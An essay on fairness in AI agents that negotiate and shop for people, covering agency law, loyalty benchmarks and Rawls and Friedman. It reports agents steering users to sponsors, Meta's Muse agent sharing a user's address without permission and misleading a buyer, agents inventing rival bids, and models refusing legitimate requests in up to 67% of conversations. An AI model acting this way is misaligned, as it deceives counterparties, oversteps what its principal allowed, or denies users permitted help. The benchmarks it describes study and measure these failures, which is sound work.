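# Fair dealing by AI agents: fair-minded agents or fair market rules

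## AI agents that trade for people, and what makes a trade fair

An AI agent is a program that takes an instruction in ordinary language and carries it out over many steps, using websites, telephones and payment systems, without a person directing each step. Most agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies now sell agents that trade on a customer's behalf by searching for goods, comparing offers, disputing bills, haggling and paying. The other party to each deal may or may not get honest treatment and a decent price.

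Human traders are protected from unfair dealing partly by each other's scruples and partly by rules such as contract law, auction procedures and refund policies. With AI agents, people can design both. A company can train an agent to treat the other side fairly, and platforms and lawmakers can change the conditions under which agents deal. It is far from obvious which of these should provide most of the protection.

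### What agents do in commerce

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists several products that already send an agent to talk to strangers. Pine AI, where Li works, sells an agent that phones companies to negotiate bills, cancel subscriptions and pursue complaints. Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses to ask about prices and availability. Voice agents in the Qwen app and on Honor's phones book restaurants and appointments, and 11x.ai runs sales outreach without a salesperson making contact.

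Shopping agents reached a wide audience in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September, and *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was at the top of Apple's App Store that month, ahead of ChatGPT. In November, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that lets agents pay through American Express, Visa and Mastercard within limits the customer sets.

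The sums that agents spend are still tiny. Stripe, a payment processor, counted $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to a New York Times report cited in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Stripe handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier, so agents accounted for roughly one dollar in two thousand. These figures cover only one processor, and Stripe's head of economic research pointed out that the technology was three months old. People seem happy to take advice from AI but reluctant to let it handle their money. The National Retail Federation found that 59% of American consumers planned to use AI for their shopping that weekend, according to NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026), while Wahba reports that 23% of adults trust generative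 AI to handle transactions for them.

Their caution has some basis. Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console.

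### Principal, agent, counterparty, provider

An agent's *principal* is the person or firm it acts for. The *counterparty* is the person or firm on the other side of the deal, whether or not they have their own agent. For example, a small business that answers Google's caller is a counterparty.

Li and Shi argue that developers have mostly built and tested agents for settings where the user is the only human present, so helping whoever is speaking is the right thing to do. When there is also a counterparty, the agent holds two conversations. In one, the principal briefs it, answers its questions and receives the results. In the other, it talks to the counterparty, who never sees the briefing and may flatter, press or probe the agent to find out what is in it. An agent that helps whoever is speaking will give away the principal's secrets.

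The *provider*, the company that builds or runs the agent, is a fourth party outside this triangle, and its interests may differ from the principal's. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic study of markets with AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which a user controls and takes from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A bowling-shoe agent works smoothly on its own platform but may steer the user towards whatever suits the platform. LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, gives the example of an agent that gathers a customer's history, compares insurance policies, negotiates and buys one. The customer saves hours and likes the price, but cannot tell whether the agent found the best offer or had a reason to promote a sponsored one.

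Muse is free, and Landymore writes that Meta hopes to cover the running costs with fees on the purchases its agents complete. A provider paid this way earns more when its agents buy than when they advise waiting. When a deal happens on Facebook Marketplace, where people sell second-hand goods to one another, Meta also owns the marketplace. An agent may therefore not be loyal to the person whose name is on the account.

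### A used car

Suppose the seller of a used car would accept no less than $12,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $15,000. Economists call these limits *reservation prices*. The $3,000 gap between them is the *surplus*, the total the two sides gain if the car is sold. The example is adapted from one in Li and Shi's study, where $15,000 is the seller's asking price.

At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 12,000 and the buyer gains 15,000 − *p*. The two gains always add up to $3,000, so every extra dollar for one side comes from the other. A price of $13,500 gives each side $1,500, while $14,800 gives the seller $2,800 and the buyer $200. But both sides get nothing if the talks break down, so they also share an interest in reaching some deal.

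This is hard because neither side can see the other's figure. The seller's agent knows about the $12,000 but has to guess at the $15,000, which creates an incentive to bluff. If the agent says that its client will not go below $14,500 and the buyer believes it, the client ends up at least $1,000 better off than with an even split. If the buyer walks away instead, the client loses the sale.

An *equilibrium* is a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Suppose each agent names one figure, and the sale goes through, at the midpoint, only if the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's. If both name $14,000, they are in equilibrium, because the seller's agent would lose the sale by asking for more and get a lower price by asking for less, while the buyer's agent would lose the sale by offering less and pay more by offering more. The same is true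 if both name $12,100 or both name $14,900. There are also equilibria with no sale. If the seller's agent asks for $16,000 and the buyer's agent offers $11,000, either could make the sale happen alone only by accepting a price worse for its client than no deal. An equilibrium is stable, but it can heavily favour one side or leave both without a sale that would have benefited them.

AI agents make bargaining easier. Economists' standard models assume that people are impatient because their time is scarce. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can open talks months ahead, run many of them at once and keep each going for longer. The car buyer's agent could haggle with forty sellers for a week. More buyers and sellers who would both gain from a trade should then find each other.

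In the car sale, $12,100 and $14,900 are equally efficient, since the car goes to the person who values it more in both cases. Shahidi and colleagues say that greater efficiency does not determine how the parties share the gain, and they cite the internet as a precedent. Many economists expected it to eliminate price differences between sellers by making prices easy to compare, but it largely failed to. Sellers can also respond to clever buying agents by making their prices harder to compare.

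### Three senses of fairness

People who call a deal unfair may be objecting to how the parties reached it, how much each party got, or who got to take part.

*Fair process* means no lies, no undue pressure and no hidden terms. In Li and Shi's version of the car sale, the buyer offers $11,500 in cash, take it or leave it, and mentions two other cars to see that afternoon. This is hard bargaining if the two cars exist, and a lie told to hurry the seller if they don't. A seller's agent that declines to reveal the seller's $12,000 minimum is keeping a confidence, and Li and Shi count revealing it as a failure. But an agent that claims the minimum is $14,500 has said something untrue. Some negotiators see little wrong with such bluffs, so even this sense of fairness, the plainest of the three, is disputed in some cases.

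Fair process also covers whether an offer is honored. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a June 2026 case in which a car dealer's chatbot made a buy-back offer and the dealer then revoked it as too good. If a firm reserves the right to cancel whatever its agent promises without saying so, the counterparty is bargaining under a hidden term.

*Fair division* concerns how the surplus is split. The obvious benchmark is an even split, which puts the car's price at $13,500. If similar cars in the same town sell for $12,800, many people would call that the fair price, even though the buyer would gain nearly three times as much as the seller. Others would consider which side needs the money more. All of these standards are hard to apply in practice because the parties rarely know how large the surplus is.

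An intermediary may know more than the buyer. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes a December 2025 test in which Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one supermarket in Washington, D.C., the same dozen eggs had four different prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Instacart said that its price tests were limited, set prices at random and used no personal data, and it stopped them within two weeks of the findings. For a shopper willing to pay $5, paying the highest price instead of the lowest moved 80 cents of surplus to the seller's side. No one lied about the price, but whether the process was fair depends on whether shoppers should have known they were in an experiment.

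The middleman can also keep a share. Manchon cites Oxford researchers who studied 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more per trip, drivers' hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation, fell from over £22 to just over £19, and Uber's cut of fares rose from around 25% to 29%. Uber said it did not recognize the figures.

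*Fair access* means that nobody is shut out, or served worse, because of the agent they use. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that retailers differ over which agents they let in, and that Amazon blocks outside ones. Amazon argues that a store may decide which software can access its site. It has sued Perplexity, whose browser can shop on Amazon for its user. In August 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had blocked the browser, reasoning that the user is the one who accesses the site, but the case is continuing.

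An agent can also shut other people out. The RealReal, a site for second-hand luxury goods, lets a shopper reserve an item for 20 minutes. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) describes a test by The Verge in which Meta's agent Muse repeatedly renewed its reservations, keeping ten one-of-a-kind items from other shoppers for hours without buying any. Fair access is the only one of the three senses of fairness in which the person harmed, like these shoppers, may never have been part of the deal.

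The fairness of giving some people a worse agent is harder to judge than the fairness of shutting them out. Shahidi and colleagues expect that providers may offer a limited agent for free and a better one for a fee. They also expect that if more computing power helps an agent bargain, its price could rise with the stakes. A car buyer with the free version might then pay $14,500 where a subscriber pays $13,000. People have long been able to hire a better lawyer than their opponent has, and not everyone thinks that is unfair.

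### When the three come apart

A small sale in September 2026 shows how the other party to a trade can do badly in one sense and well in another. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, Sataua (2026) reports that Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let the AI agent Muse handle the sale as an experiment. Within a day, Muse had agreed a price with a buyer, given out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup, all without his knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was not there.

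The buyer had travelled to a stranger's door and was given false information there, which is an unfair process by any standard. Yet Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, describes the price as a lowball, so the misled buyer probably got the better side of the deal, though nobody has published what Robb would have accepted. The story rests largely on Robb's own account and screenshots. Meta replied that Muse usually asks for permission. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, notes that it was unclear at the time whether the agent had overstepped its permissions or acted on authority Robb had already given it.

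The car example separates the senses of fairness more clearly because the figures are known. Suppose the buyer is holding at $13,000, then goes up to $13,500 because the seller's agent invents a rival bidder. The lie has led to an exactly equal split of the surplus. Now suppose neither agent deceives or threatens anyone, but the seller is moving abroad on Friday and accepts $12,200. The buyer gets $2,800 of the $3,000 surplus. Some people see nothing wrong with this second deal because both sides agreed freely and both gained. For them, fairness is mostly a matter of fair process. Others think the seller's deadline should not decide who gets nearly all of the surplus. An honest sale at $13,500 can still be unfair to a third person who would also have paid $15,000 but got no reply because the seller's agent answers only agents from its own provider.

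### The agent's concern or the market's

Each of these wrongs could be remedied within the agent or outside it. A provider could train the seller's agent never to invent a bidder, to stop pushing once the price looks like an even split, and to answer every enquiry. Such an agent would have a *fairness disposition*, a lasting tendency to treat counterparties fairly whatever the rules require. Or the agent could bargain only for its principal, while *market rules* protect the other side. The term covers everything outside the agent that shapes a deal: the trading procedure, mediators, platform terms and the law. A marketplace could confirm that rival bids are real, specify how the price is set, and require sellers to deal with any buyer's agent.

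A fair-minded agent that stops at $13,500 when it could have got $14,800 costs its seller $1,300. The seller may never have agreed to that and can switch to a tougher agent. A rule that binds every seller removes that reason to switch, but someone has to write it, and someone has to be able to check that traders follow it. A marketplace can look up whether a rival bid exists, but it has no easy way to find out that the seller would have accepted $12,000, even though the seller's agent had that figure from the start.

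## Loyal, conflicted, fair-minded and rule-bound agents

A fair-minded agent can cost the seller money, and so can an agent that steers the car to a dealer who pays its provider or one that refuses to invent a rival bidder. Critics sometimes call all three *half-loyal*. Narrower terms are useful because this one doesn't distinguish agents by who ends up with the money or whether the seller agreed to give it up.

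### Four kinds of agent

A *loyal agent* pursues only its principal's interests within the task. When it acts for the seller of the used car, it tries to get the highest price it can, allowing for the risk that the buyer walks away. A purely loyal agent would invent a rival bidder if doing so would raise the price at no risk to the seller.

A *conflicted agent* also serves its provider or a platform or a paying seller, usually without the principal's knowledge. Suppose the principal is selling a car. A private buyer would pay $14,000, while a dealer offers $13,000 and gives the agent's provider $200 for every car it sends. A conflicted agent recommends the dealer. The principal loses $1,000 so that the provider gains $200, and may never hear about the private buyer.

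A *fair-minded agent* gives the counterparty's gains and losses some weight of their own when it decides. If that weight is *w*, a seller's agent maximises the seller's gain plus *w* times the buyer's. At *w* = 0 the agent is loyal, and at *w* = 1 it counts a dollar for the buyer as much as a dollar for the seller. When *w* is below 1, each extra dollar on the price still adds 1 − *w* to the agent's total, so an agent that knew the buyer's limit and was sure of the sale would charge the full $15,000. It would stop at $13,500 only if it also preferred to divide the surplus evenly.

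The weight does matter when the agent is unsure of the buyer's limit. Suppose the agent must name one final price and knows only that the limit lies between $12,000 and $15,000, with every figure equally likely. If it asks for 12,000 + *x*, the chance of a sale is (3,000 − *x*)/3,000, the seller gains *x*, and a buyer who accepts gains (3,000 − *x*)/2 on average. The agent's total is highest at *x* = 3,000 × (1 − *w*)/(2 − *w*). A loyal agent therefore asks for $13,500, which half of buyers accept. An agent with *w* = ½ asks for $13,000, which two-thirds accept. Counting failed sales as zero, the seller's average gain falls from $750 to $667, while the buyer's rises from $375 to $667. The buyer gains $292 from the agent's modest concern, more than the $83 the seller loses, because fewer sales fall through.

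A *rule-bound agent* is loyal within fixed limits, such as honesty and legality, which it observes even when breaking them would benefit the person it represents. Like a loyal agent, it accepts a buyer's offer of $14,800 and keeps the seller's minimum secret, but it does not invent a rival bidder. If that lie would have raised the price from $13,000 to $13,500, the rule costs the seller $500. The agent gives the buyer's gain no weight of its own, so it does not help a buyer who overpays through ignorance.

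A fair-minded agent may still lie where a rule-bound agent would not. Suppose the buyer asks whether the car has been in a crash, and it has. Lying would earn the seller $1,500 and cost the buyer $2,000. An agent with *w* = ½ counts the buyer's loss as $1,000 and lies. A rule-bound agent tells the truth or declines to answer, whatever the figures. A provider could, however, build an agent that is both fair-minded and honest.

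The same distinctions separate the cases that critics group together. A hidden kickback takes $1,000 from the seller, who cannot object without knowing about it. Open concern for the counterparty also costs the seller money, but that money goes to the buyer, and a seller who chose an agent advertised as splitting the difference has agreed to this. A refusal to lie costs the seller only what lying would have brought in. Evidence that kickbacks leave people worse off therefore does not show that the other two do. But if a provider trains its agent to go easy on buyers and doesn't tell sellers, they too lose money without having agreed to it.

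### What the law expects of human agents

Brokers, lawyers and estate agents have long dealt for other people, and courts have worked out what they owe their clients. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the standard summary of these rules for the United States. American courts treat a restatement as an authority, although it is not a statute. The general principle is that an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship. Agents may not use their position to get a material benefit from a third party, deal with the principal on behalf of the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or secrets for their own purposes or a third party's.

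The rule on side benefits is strict. DeMott (2007), in *Disloyal Agents*, describes a law professor who bought a house in Nebraska in 1926. He offered $500 more than the lowest price the owner had told her agent she would take, and the agent kept the $500. The equivalent in the car sale would be an agent that sells for $12,500 and hands over $12,000. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, also discusses its example of a jockey who accepts $500 from a horse's owner to ride in a race. A gambler secretly promises him $5,000 if the horse wins, and it does. The jockey has breached his duty even though he and the owner both wanted to win. The owner may have later races in mind, and the bonus could tempt the jockey to push the horse harder than the owner would like. By the same reasoning, a client can complain of a secret commission without proving a loss.

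The principal's consent removes most of these prohibitions. The agent must obtain it in good faith, disclose every fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, and deal fairly with the principal. The consent must also cover a particular act or a specified type of act, and DeMott notes that open-ended advance consent has no effect. A provider would probably satisfy this test if it explained that its agent usually stops at an even split and the seller agreed, but a line in the terms of service saying that the agent "may consider other interests" would probably be too vague.

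Someone who acts for both buyer and seller must tell each of them so and deal fairly with both. The agent owes the counterparty this fairness only because the counterparty is also a principal.

A contract can also put some decisions outside the duty of loyalty. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* gives the example of an auction house acting for the owner of a painting. The contract commonly lets the auction house cancel a sale if it believes in good faith that the catalogue named the wrong artist and that the purchaser could hold it liable. Cancelling hurts the owner and protects the purchaser, but it is not disloyal because the contract allows it.

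The law also limits an agent's loyalty. Agents need to follow only lawful instructions, and they are liable for their own torts. A tort is a civil wrong, such as fraud, for which the victim can claim damages. According to Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025), the agent is liable whether or not the principal is. A Saylor Academy textbook adds that this is true even if the principal ordered the wrong. If a salesman says that a crashed car has never been in an accident, the buyer can sue him for fraud even if the seller told him to say it. The buyer can also sue the seller for authorising the lie.

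The law thus expects human agents to behave roughly like rule-bound agents. They must not defraud the buyer, but they owe the buyer no part of the surplus. A negotiator who settled for $13,500 out of sympathy for the buyer, without asking the seller, would probably breach their duty to the seller.

It is less clear how this applies to software, which has no money or licence to lose. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, gives the example of a homeowner who wants an agent to tell buyers that a house with a crack in it is well maintained. A human estate agent has reason to refuse because the buyers could sue and the state could revoke the agent's licence. A language model without safeguards faces neither risk and may write the false description.

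The provider could take responsibility for the software, but Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found none that accepted an agent's duties. He argues that if the contract creates no agency relationship, the usual duties do not arise. DeMott's account of the case law is somewhat more favorable to users. In that account, courts look at the relationship an agreement creates, and if one party acts for the other and under its control, a clause disclaiming the duties does not remove them.

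### The $25 difference

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) describe a shopper who asks an agent to find an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The shopper has the right item within budget and may never learn of the lower price. Little seems to have gone wrong by the usual standards for AI models, which are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

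In Riedl and Desai's next example, there is no kickback. An agent looking for a phonograph under $500 buys the more expensive of two identical ones because its seller has pledged to help end animal cruelty, a cause that matches values from the agent's training. Riedl and Desai argue that the developer has imposed its own idea of harmlessness on the purchase and that this, too, falls short of loyalty. They conclude that developers should train agents to be loyal to the principal except where that would break the law. Their argument would apply equally to an agent that paid $25 extra because the seller was struggling, so it counts against fair-minded agents as well as conflicted ones, at least when the principal hasn't agreed.

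*Agents Aren't Agents* argues, by contrast, that undivided loyalty to the user is impossible unless someone overrides the safeguards. The companies that train, host and package a model all set rules for it before the user types anything, and their safety rules take priority over the user's instructions. An agent that served only the user would be what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", ready to carry out illegal or harmful orders.

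These positions are closer than they look. Riedl and Desai make an exception for illegality, so their loyal agent would not hide the crack in the house either. An agent can also follow rules from several companies while working for the benefit of one person. Undivided loyalty is impossible if it means loyalty without limits, but the law has never required that of anyone.

The disagreement is about safeguards that are stricter than the law. Suppose the law allows a bluff about the seller's minimum price, but the provider's honesty rule forbids it. By Riedl and Desai's reasoning, the rule is disloyal because it takes a lawful advantage away from the seller. The reply is that any responsible provider will have some rules of this kind, so a standard of loyalty under which all such rules are disloyal is not much use.

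Disclosure would settle many of these cases. The phonograph agent could have mentioned both prices and asked whether the seller's pledge was worth $25, and a provider could tell customers that its agent does not bluff. But shoppers don't want to approve every small judgment an agent makes, and much would depend on how specific a general consent has to be.

### How researchers measure loyalty

Li and Shi's test, PrincipalBench, has 75 items. Each item gives the agent a task and some private facts, and another language model plays a counterparty who tries to extract information or concessions. In the car sale, the seller wants the agent to conceal both her $12,000 minimum and her eagerness to sell. Li and Shi look for six kinds of failure:

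| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Leakage | The agent tells the buyer that the seller would take $12,000. |
| Capitulation | The buyer threatens to leave, and the agent accepts $11,500. |
| Posture | The agent gives no figure but remarks that the seller is keen to be done. |
| Authoring | The agent drafts a listing that mentions the $12,000. |
| Moderation | Acting for a witness to an incident, the agent names the other people who saw it. |
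| Sanity | The seller asks for a summary of her own notes, and the agent refuses. |

The last kind is there because an agent that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of the items, with and without instructions on how to be loyal. Two language models judged whether the agent had failed, and a program searched the transcripts for leaked facts. Nine *selective* models, including Claude Sonnet and several versions of Gemini, failed at most 19.5% of the time. Three *over-refusing* models failed far more often, with GPT-5-mini at 53.6%, GPT-5 at 71.1% and Qwen3.5-27B at 75.3%. GLM-4.6 fell in between at 46%. The over-refusing models leaked secrets in only 3% of conversations but turned down legitimate requests in 67%. The selective models leaked in 12% and over-refused in 14%. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the kinds of failure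 are likely to stay relevant longer than the percentages.

Telling a model to be more guarded did not reliably help. Li and Shi wrote seven rules, including one to treat the counterparty as a stranger whose claims of urgency are tactics. In a single run, the rules cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12%, but GPT-5-mini's rose from 44% to 76%.

Li and Shi also trained small models to imitate larger ones that had the rules. After one round of training, a small Qwen model leaked 13 times and over-refused 32 times in 108 conversations. After a second round, it leaked 9 times and over-refused 35 times. Reinforcement learning and extra training data did not produce a model that did well on both measures. They conclude that the trade-off between leaking and over-refusing is structural.

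Their evidence for a trade-off is stronger than their evidence for a fixed limit. A small Llama model trained the same way got down to 7 leaks and 15 over-refusals, fewer of each than the Qwen model had in any round. Still, the trade-off has appeared elsewhere. When Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, gave Li and Shi's rules to another Qwen model, the share of its negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. Greenwood wrote an explicit contract of loyalty for GPT-4o-mini and tested it on 40 consumer scenarios. The model failed seven, each time by declining to do something it should have done. In one, it would not estimate the value of a 2018 Honda Civic, on the grounds that its authority covered only purchases.

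Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* directly measures whether an agent gets a good price, which none of the above does. In its tests, an agent books meetings or buys a product for its user. The main score is the share of the available gain that the agent wins for its principal. In the car sale, the seller's agent would score (*p* − 12,000)/3,000, which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.93 at $14,800. A second score compares each step with what a competent negotiator would have done. When Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as buyers, they closed nearly every sale, but all four scored close to zero on price, leaving the seller almost the whole surplus.

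In 95% of its purchases, GPT-4.1 neither gathered information properly nor pushed for a better price. The other three usually negotiated diligently and still got poor deals. These results don't reflect generosity, but the price score alone can't show that, because fair-minded and inept agents both get worse prices than they could have.

Liu's test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, uses a scripted counterparty so that every agent faces the same opponent. It combines 252 situations with seven tactics, such as false deadlines and stonewalling, to produce 1,764 scenarios. Liu takes five duties from agency law: loyalty, staying within authority, confidentiality, candor and diligence. An agent achieves "faithful success" if it breaches none of the first three and either reaches an acceptable deal or walks away when there is none.

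Across 17 models with public weights, faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%, compared with 92% for a simple program that Liu wrote by hand. Of all the agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. All but one of the models revealed the principal's limit more often than they accepted a deal worse than that limit. When Liu's program added one sentence disclosing its limit, its share of the best achievable gain fell from 70% to zero. This is a worst case, because the scripted opponent always exploits a disclosed limit and real opponents often don't.

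Liu and Microsoft would judge a fair-minded agent differently. Liu counts an agent as disloyal only if it accepts a deal worse than the principal's limit, so a seller's agent that stops at $13,500 when it could have had $14,800 is fully loyal. By Microsoft's measure, the same agent gives up nearly half of the available gain. The Restatement's duty to act for the principal's benefit is closer to Microsoft's measure, unless the seller has consented.

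Of these four tests, only Greenwood's checks for a conflicted agent. In one scenario, a user wants a television for under $800, and the agent would earn a 3% commission on certain sales. The agent passes if the commission does not affect its advice and it either discloses the commission or leaves out the televisions that would earn it. GPT-4o-mini passed every time the commission check applied, but the check applied in only three of 47 scenarios, and the model had just read a contract forbidding the conduct being checked for. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave if its provider had told it to favour a seller.

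### Harm to the counterparty

Suppose the seller's agent falsely says that someone else has offered $14,500, and the buyer agrees to pay $14,600. The agent has not leaked or conceded anything, so it commits none of the six failures in PrincipalBench. It scores 0.87 on Microsoft's price scale and counts as a complete success on Liu's headline measure.

PrincipalBench protects outsiders only in its moderation items, and there it protects only their confidences. One of Li and Shi's seven rules tells agents to show firmness without making things up, but they don't score whether agents follow it. Microsoft's price scale counts every dollar the counterparty loses within the bargaining range as a gain. Microsoft acknowledges that pushing too hard can damage a valuable relationship, but that concern is about the principal's future dealings and would not protect a stranger.

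Liu comes closest to scoring agents on whether they lie to the counterparty. His duty of candor forbids false factual claims on the principal's behalf. He designed a way for a language model to check what agents tell the counterparty, but he did not use it for the published results. The candor figure he reports is about agents that misstate an offer to their own principal.

In a few of Greenwood's business scenarios, the other side's interests count. In one, a customer asks for a refund on day 31. The shop's policy allows 30 days, but state law requires 60, and the shop's agent must follow the law. The model passed this scenario and two others about putting the law first. It also passed the only scenario in which both sides' agents owe duties of loyalty, where Greenwood looks for mutual disclosure and objective criteria.

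In one of the consumer scenarios, by contrast, the user wants a credit report on John Doe to give to a bank, and the model declines, citing privacy. Greenwood counts this as a failure because a good agent would have produced the report with care for the bank that relies on it. But the refusal may also have protected Doe, and classifying it as over-refusal doesn't account for that.

Li and Shi point to a case in which the omission could matter. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, found that the training had contributed to dishonesty, and dropped it for Opus 4.8. Honesty recovered, but the new model was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. A developer that judged the two versions only by how well they served their principals might have kept the training.

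## Is fairness a matter for the rules or for those who act under them?

Long before software could negotiate, people disagreed about whether traders should care about the other side or leave its protection to the rules. The American philosopher John Rawls gave institutions most of the responsibility for fairness, and the economist Milton Friedman took a similar view of business. G. A. Cohen and Liam Murphy thought this left individuals with too little responsibility, and Joseph Heath looked for a position in between. They wrote mostly about taxes, wages and corporate management, but their disagreement also applies to a simple sale.

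### A misread car

Suppose a woman is selling a car she inherited. She thinks it is the standard model and asks $13,000. A buyer recognises it as a rare version. A dealer across town would give her $17,000 for it, and the buyer could resell it to a collector for $18,000. No law requires him to tell her any of this. She doesn't ask, and he says nothing false.

If he keeps quiet and pays the $13,000, he gains $5,000. She thinks she has done well but is $4,000 worse off than if she had gone to the dealer. If he tells her and they agree on $17,500, each gains $500. The total gain is $1,000 in both cases, so his silence only moves $4,500 from her to him.

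### Rawls's division of labour

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls held that the main subject of justice is the *basic structure* of society, the way its major institutions assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. These institutions include the constitution, the family, the forms of property and the organisation of the economy. He proposed two principles for them, the first of which guarantees everyone the same basic liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and permits inequalities of income and wealth only if they bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. This limit on inequality is the *difference principle*.

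Neither principle applies directly to a single sale, and Rawls had a practical reason for this. Even if everyone starts with a fair share and every deal is fair, decades of deals can leave a few families with enough wealth to dominate politics and secure the best positions for their children. The buyer and seller in any one deal cannot foresee this. Rawls compared the remedy to the draft in professional basketball, where the weakest teams get first choice of new players. The draft keeps the teams evenly matched from year to year, so during a game each team can simply try to win.

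In society, taxes, inheritance law and public education serve the same purpose as the draft. As long as they serve it well, people who obey the rules may pursue their own ends, and whatever distribution results is just. Rawls had no separate standard, such as an even split, for judging the outcome.

In a society like this, the silent sale is acceptable. The buyer has followed the rules, and if people with his expertise grow rich at the expense of people without it, the tax system should deal with that. But he can't use this defence in a country whose taxes and schools don't correct such inequalities.

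Rawls did not think that obeying the law was all that people owed each other. *Justice, Institutions, and Luck* (Halliday, 2013) quotes his warning that principles for institutions "must not be confused" with principles for individuals. The buyer might still owe the seller some candour as a matter of personal morality, but not because of the difference principle.

Any legal duty to speak up would belong to *private law*, which includes the law of contract, property and torts. Scholars disagree about whether Rawls's principles apply to it. Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana (2022) write that almost all scholars had held that they do not. On that view, the basic structure consists of little more than constitutional liberties and taxation.

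Rawls himself caused some of the confusion about whether private law belongs to the basic structure of society. Zanitelli (2019), in *Rawls and private law*, points to a passage that separates the basic structure from the rules people follow in particular transactions. The next paragraph seems to include contract law, with its rules on fraud and duress, in the basic structure. Zanitelli reports that the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in 2015 that the contradiction is only apparent and that private law is part of the structure. *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law* lists Scheffler among a wide range of scholars who have begun to reject the older view that private law falls outside it. Zanitelli agrees that private law must conform to Rawls's principles but gives it a secondary role, because Rawls did not expect it to prevent large inequalities.

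This affects what the car seller can complain about. On the older view, lawmakers deciding whether buyers must speak up would consider personal autonomy, or how to remedy wrongs between individuals. If Scheffler is right, they must also consider how the rule combines with taxes and everything else to determine people's shares. The law could then be unjust in allowing the buyer's silence, but the seller's complaint about that law would be against the lawmakers.

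Rawls also wanted the rules for transactions to be simple and practical. "Don't lie" is simpler than "share what you know", which raises the questions of how sure a buyer has to be and how much of his research he must give away.

### Profit within the rules

Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, reached a similar division by considering an employee's duties. A corporate executive works for the company's owners, and the job is normally to make them as much money as possible while conforming to society's basic rules, including "those embodied in ethical custom". An executive who holds prices down to fight inflation, or cuts pollution further than the law and the company's interests require, is spending other people's money, which Friedman compared to imposing a tax without a vote. He also doubted that executives would know how to reduce inflation, and thought that owners might fire those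 who tried.

Friedman did not object to people being generous at their own expense, so it matters whose money the car buyer is using. If he is buying for himself, he is free to tell the seller and give up the $4,500. If he is buying for a dealership, the dealership loses the $4,500, and by Friedman's reasoning he should get the owner's agreement first. American agency law similarly lets a principal consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal.

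Friedman's doubts about competence barely apply here. An executive cannot know whether a lower price will reduce inflation, but the buyer knows exactly what would help the seller and could provide that help in one sentence.

It is also unclear whether Friedman's rules, which call for "open and free competition without deception or fraud", allow silence. Many traders wouldn't call silence deception, but if dealers in the area customarily tell private sellers about mistakes this large, ethical custom would require disclosure. Friedman's case for markets also relies on the idea that everyone who trades benefits, since otherwise they wouldn't trade. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he added that the exchange must be "bi-laterally voluntary and informed". The car seller agreed voluntarily but was not informed, and she lost $4,000.

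Both Rawls and Friedman left redistribution to the government. For Rawls, however, the justice of ordinary dealings depended on the government actually doing it.

Friedman restated his view in a 2005 exchange with John Mackey, a founder of the grocery chain Whole Foods. In the passage quoted in *What is the social responsibility of business?* (2005), he calls maximising profit an end for the business but a means for society, because private property and free markets let people cooperate without compulsion. This makes the silent sale harder to defend. If profit is justified by what it does for society, a profit that only moves money from an uninformed person to an informed one needs further justification.

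### Cohen's argument for an ethos

Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford, attacked Rawls's division of labour in "Where the Action Is" (1997), later reprinted as a chapter of *Rescuing Justice and Equality*. According to *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (3)* (2009), the chapter aims to show that principles of distributive justice apply to "legally unconstrained choices".

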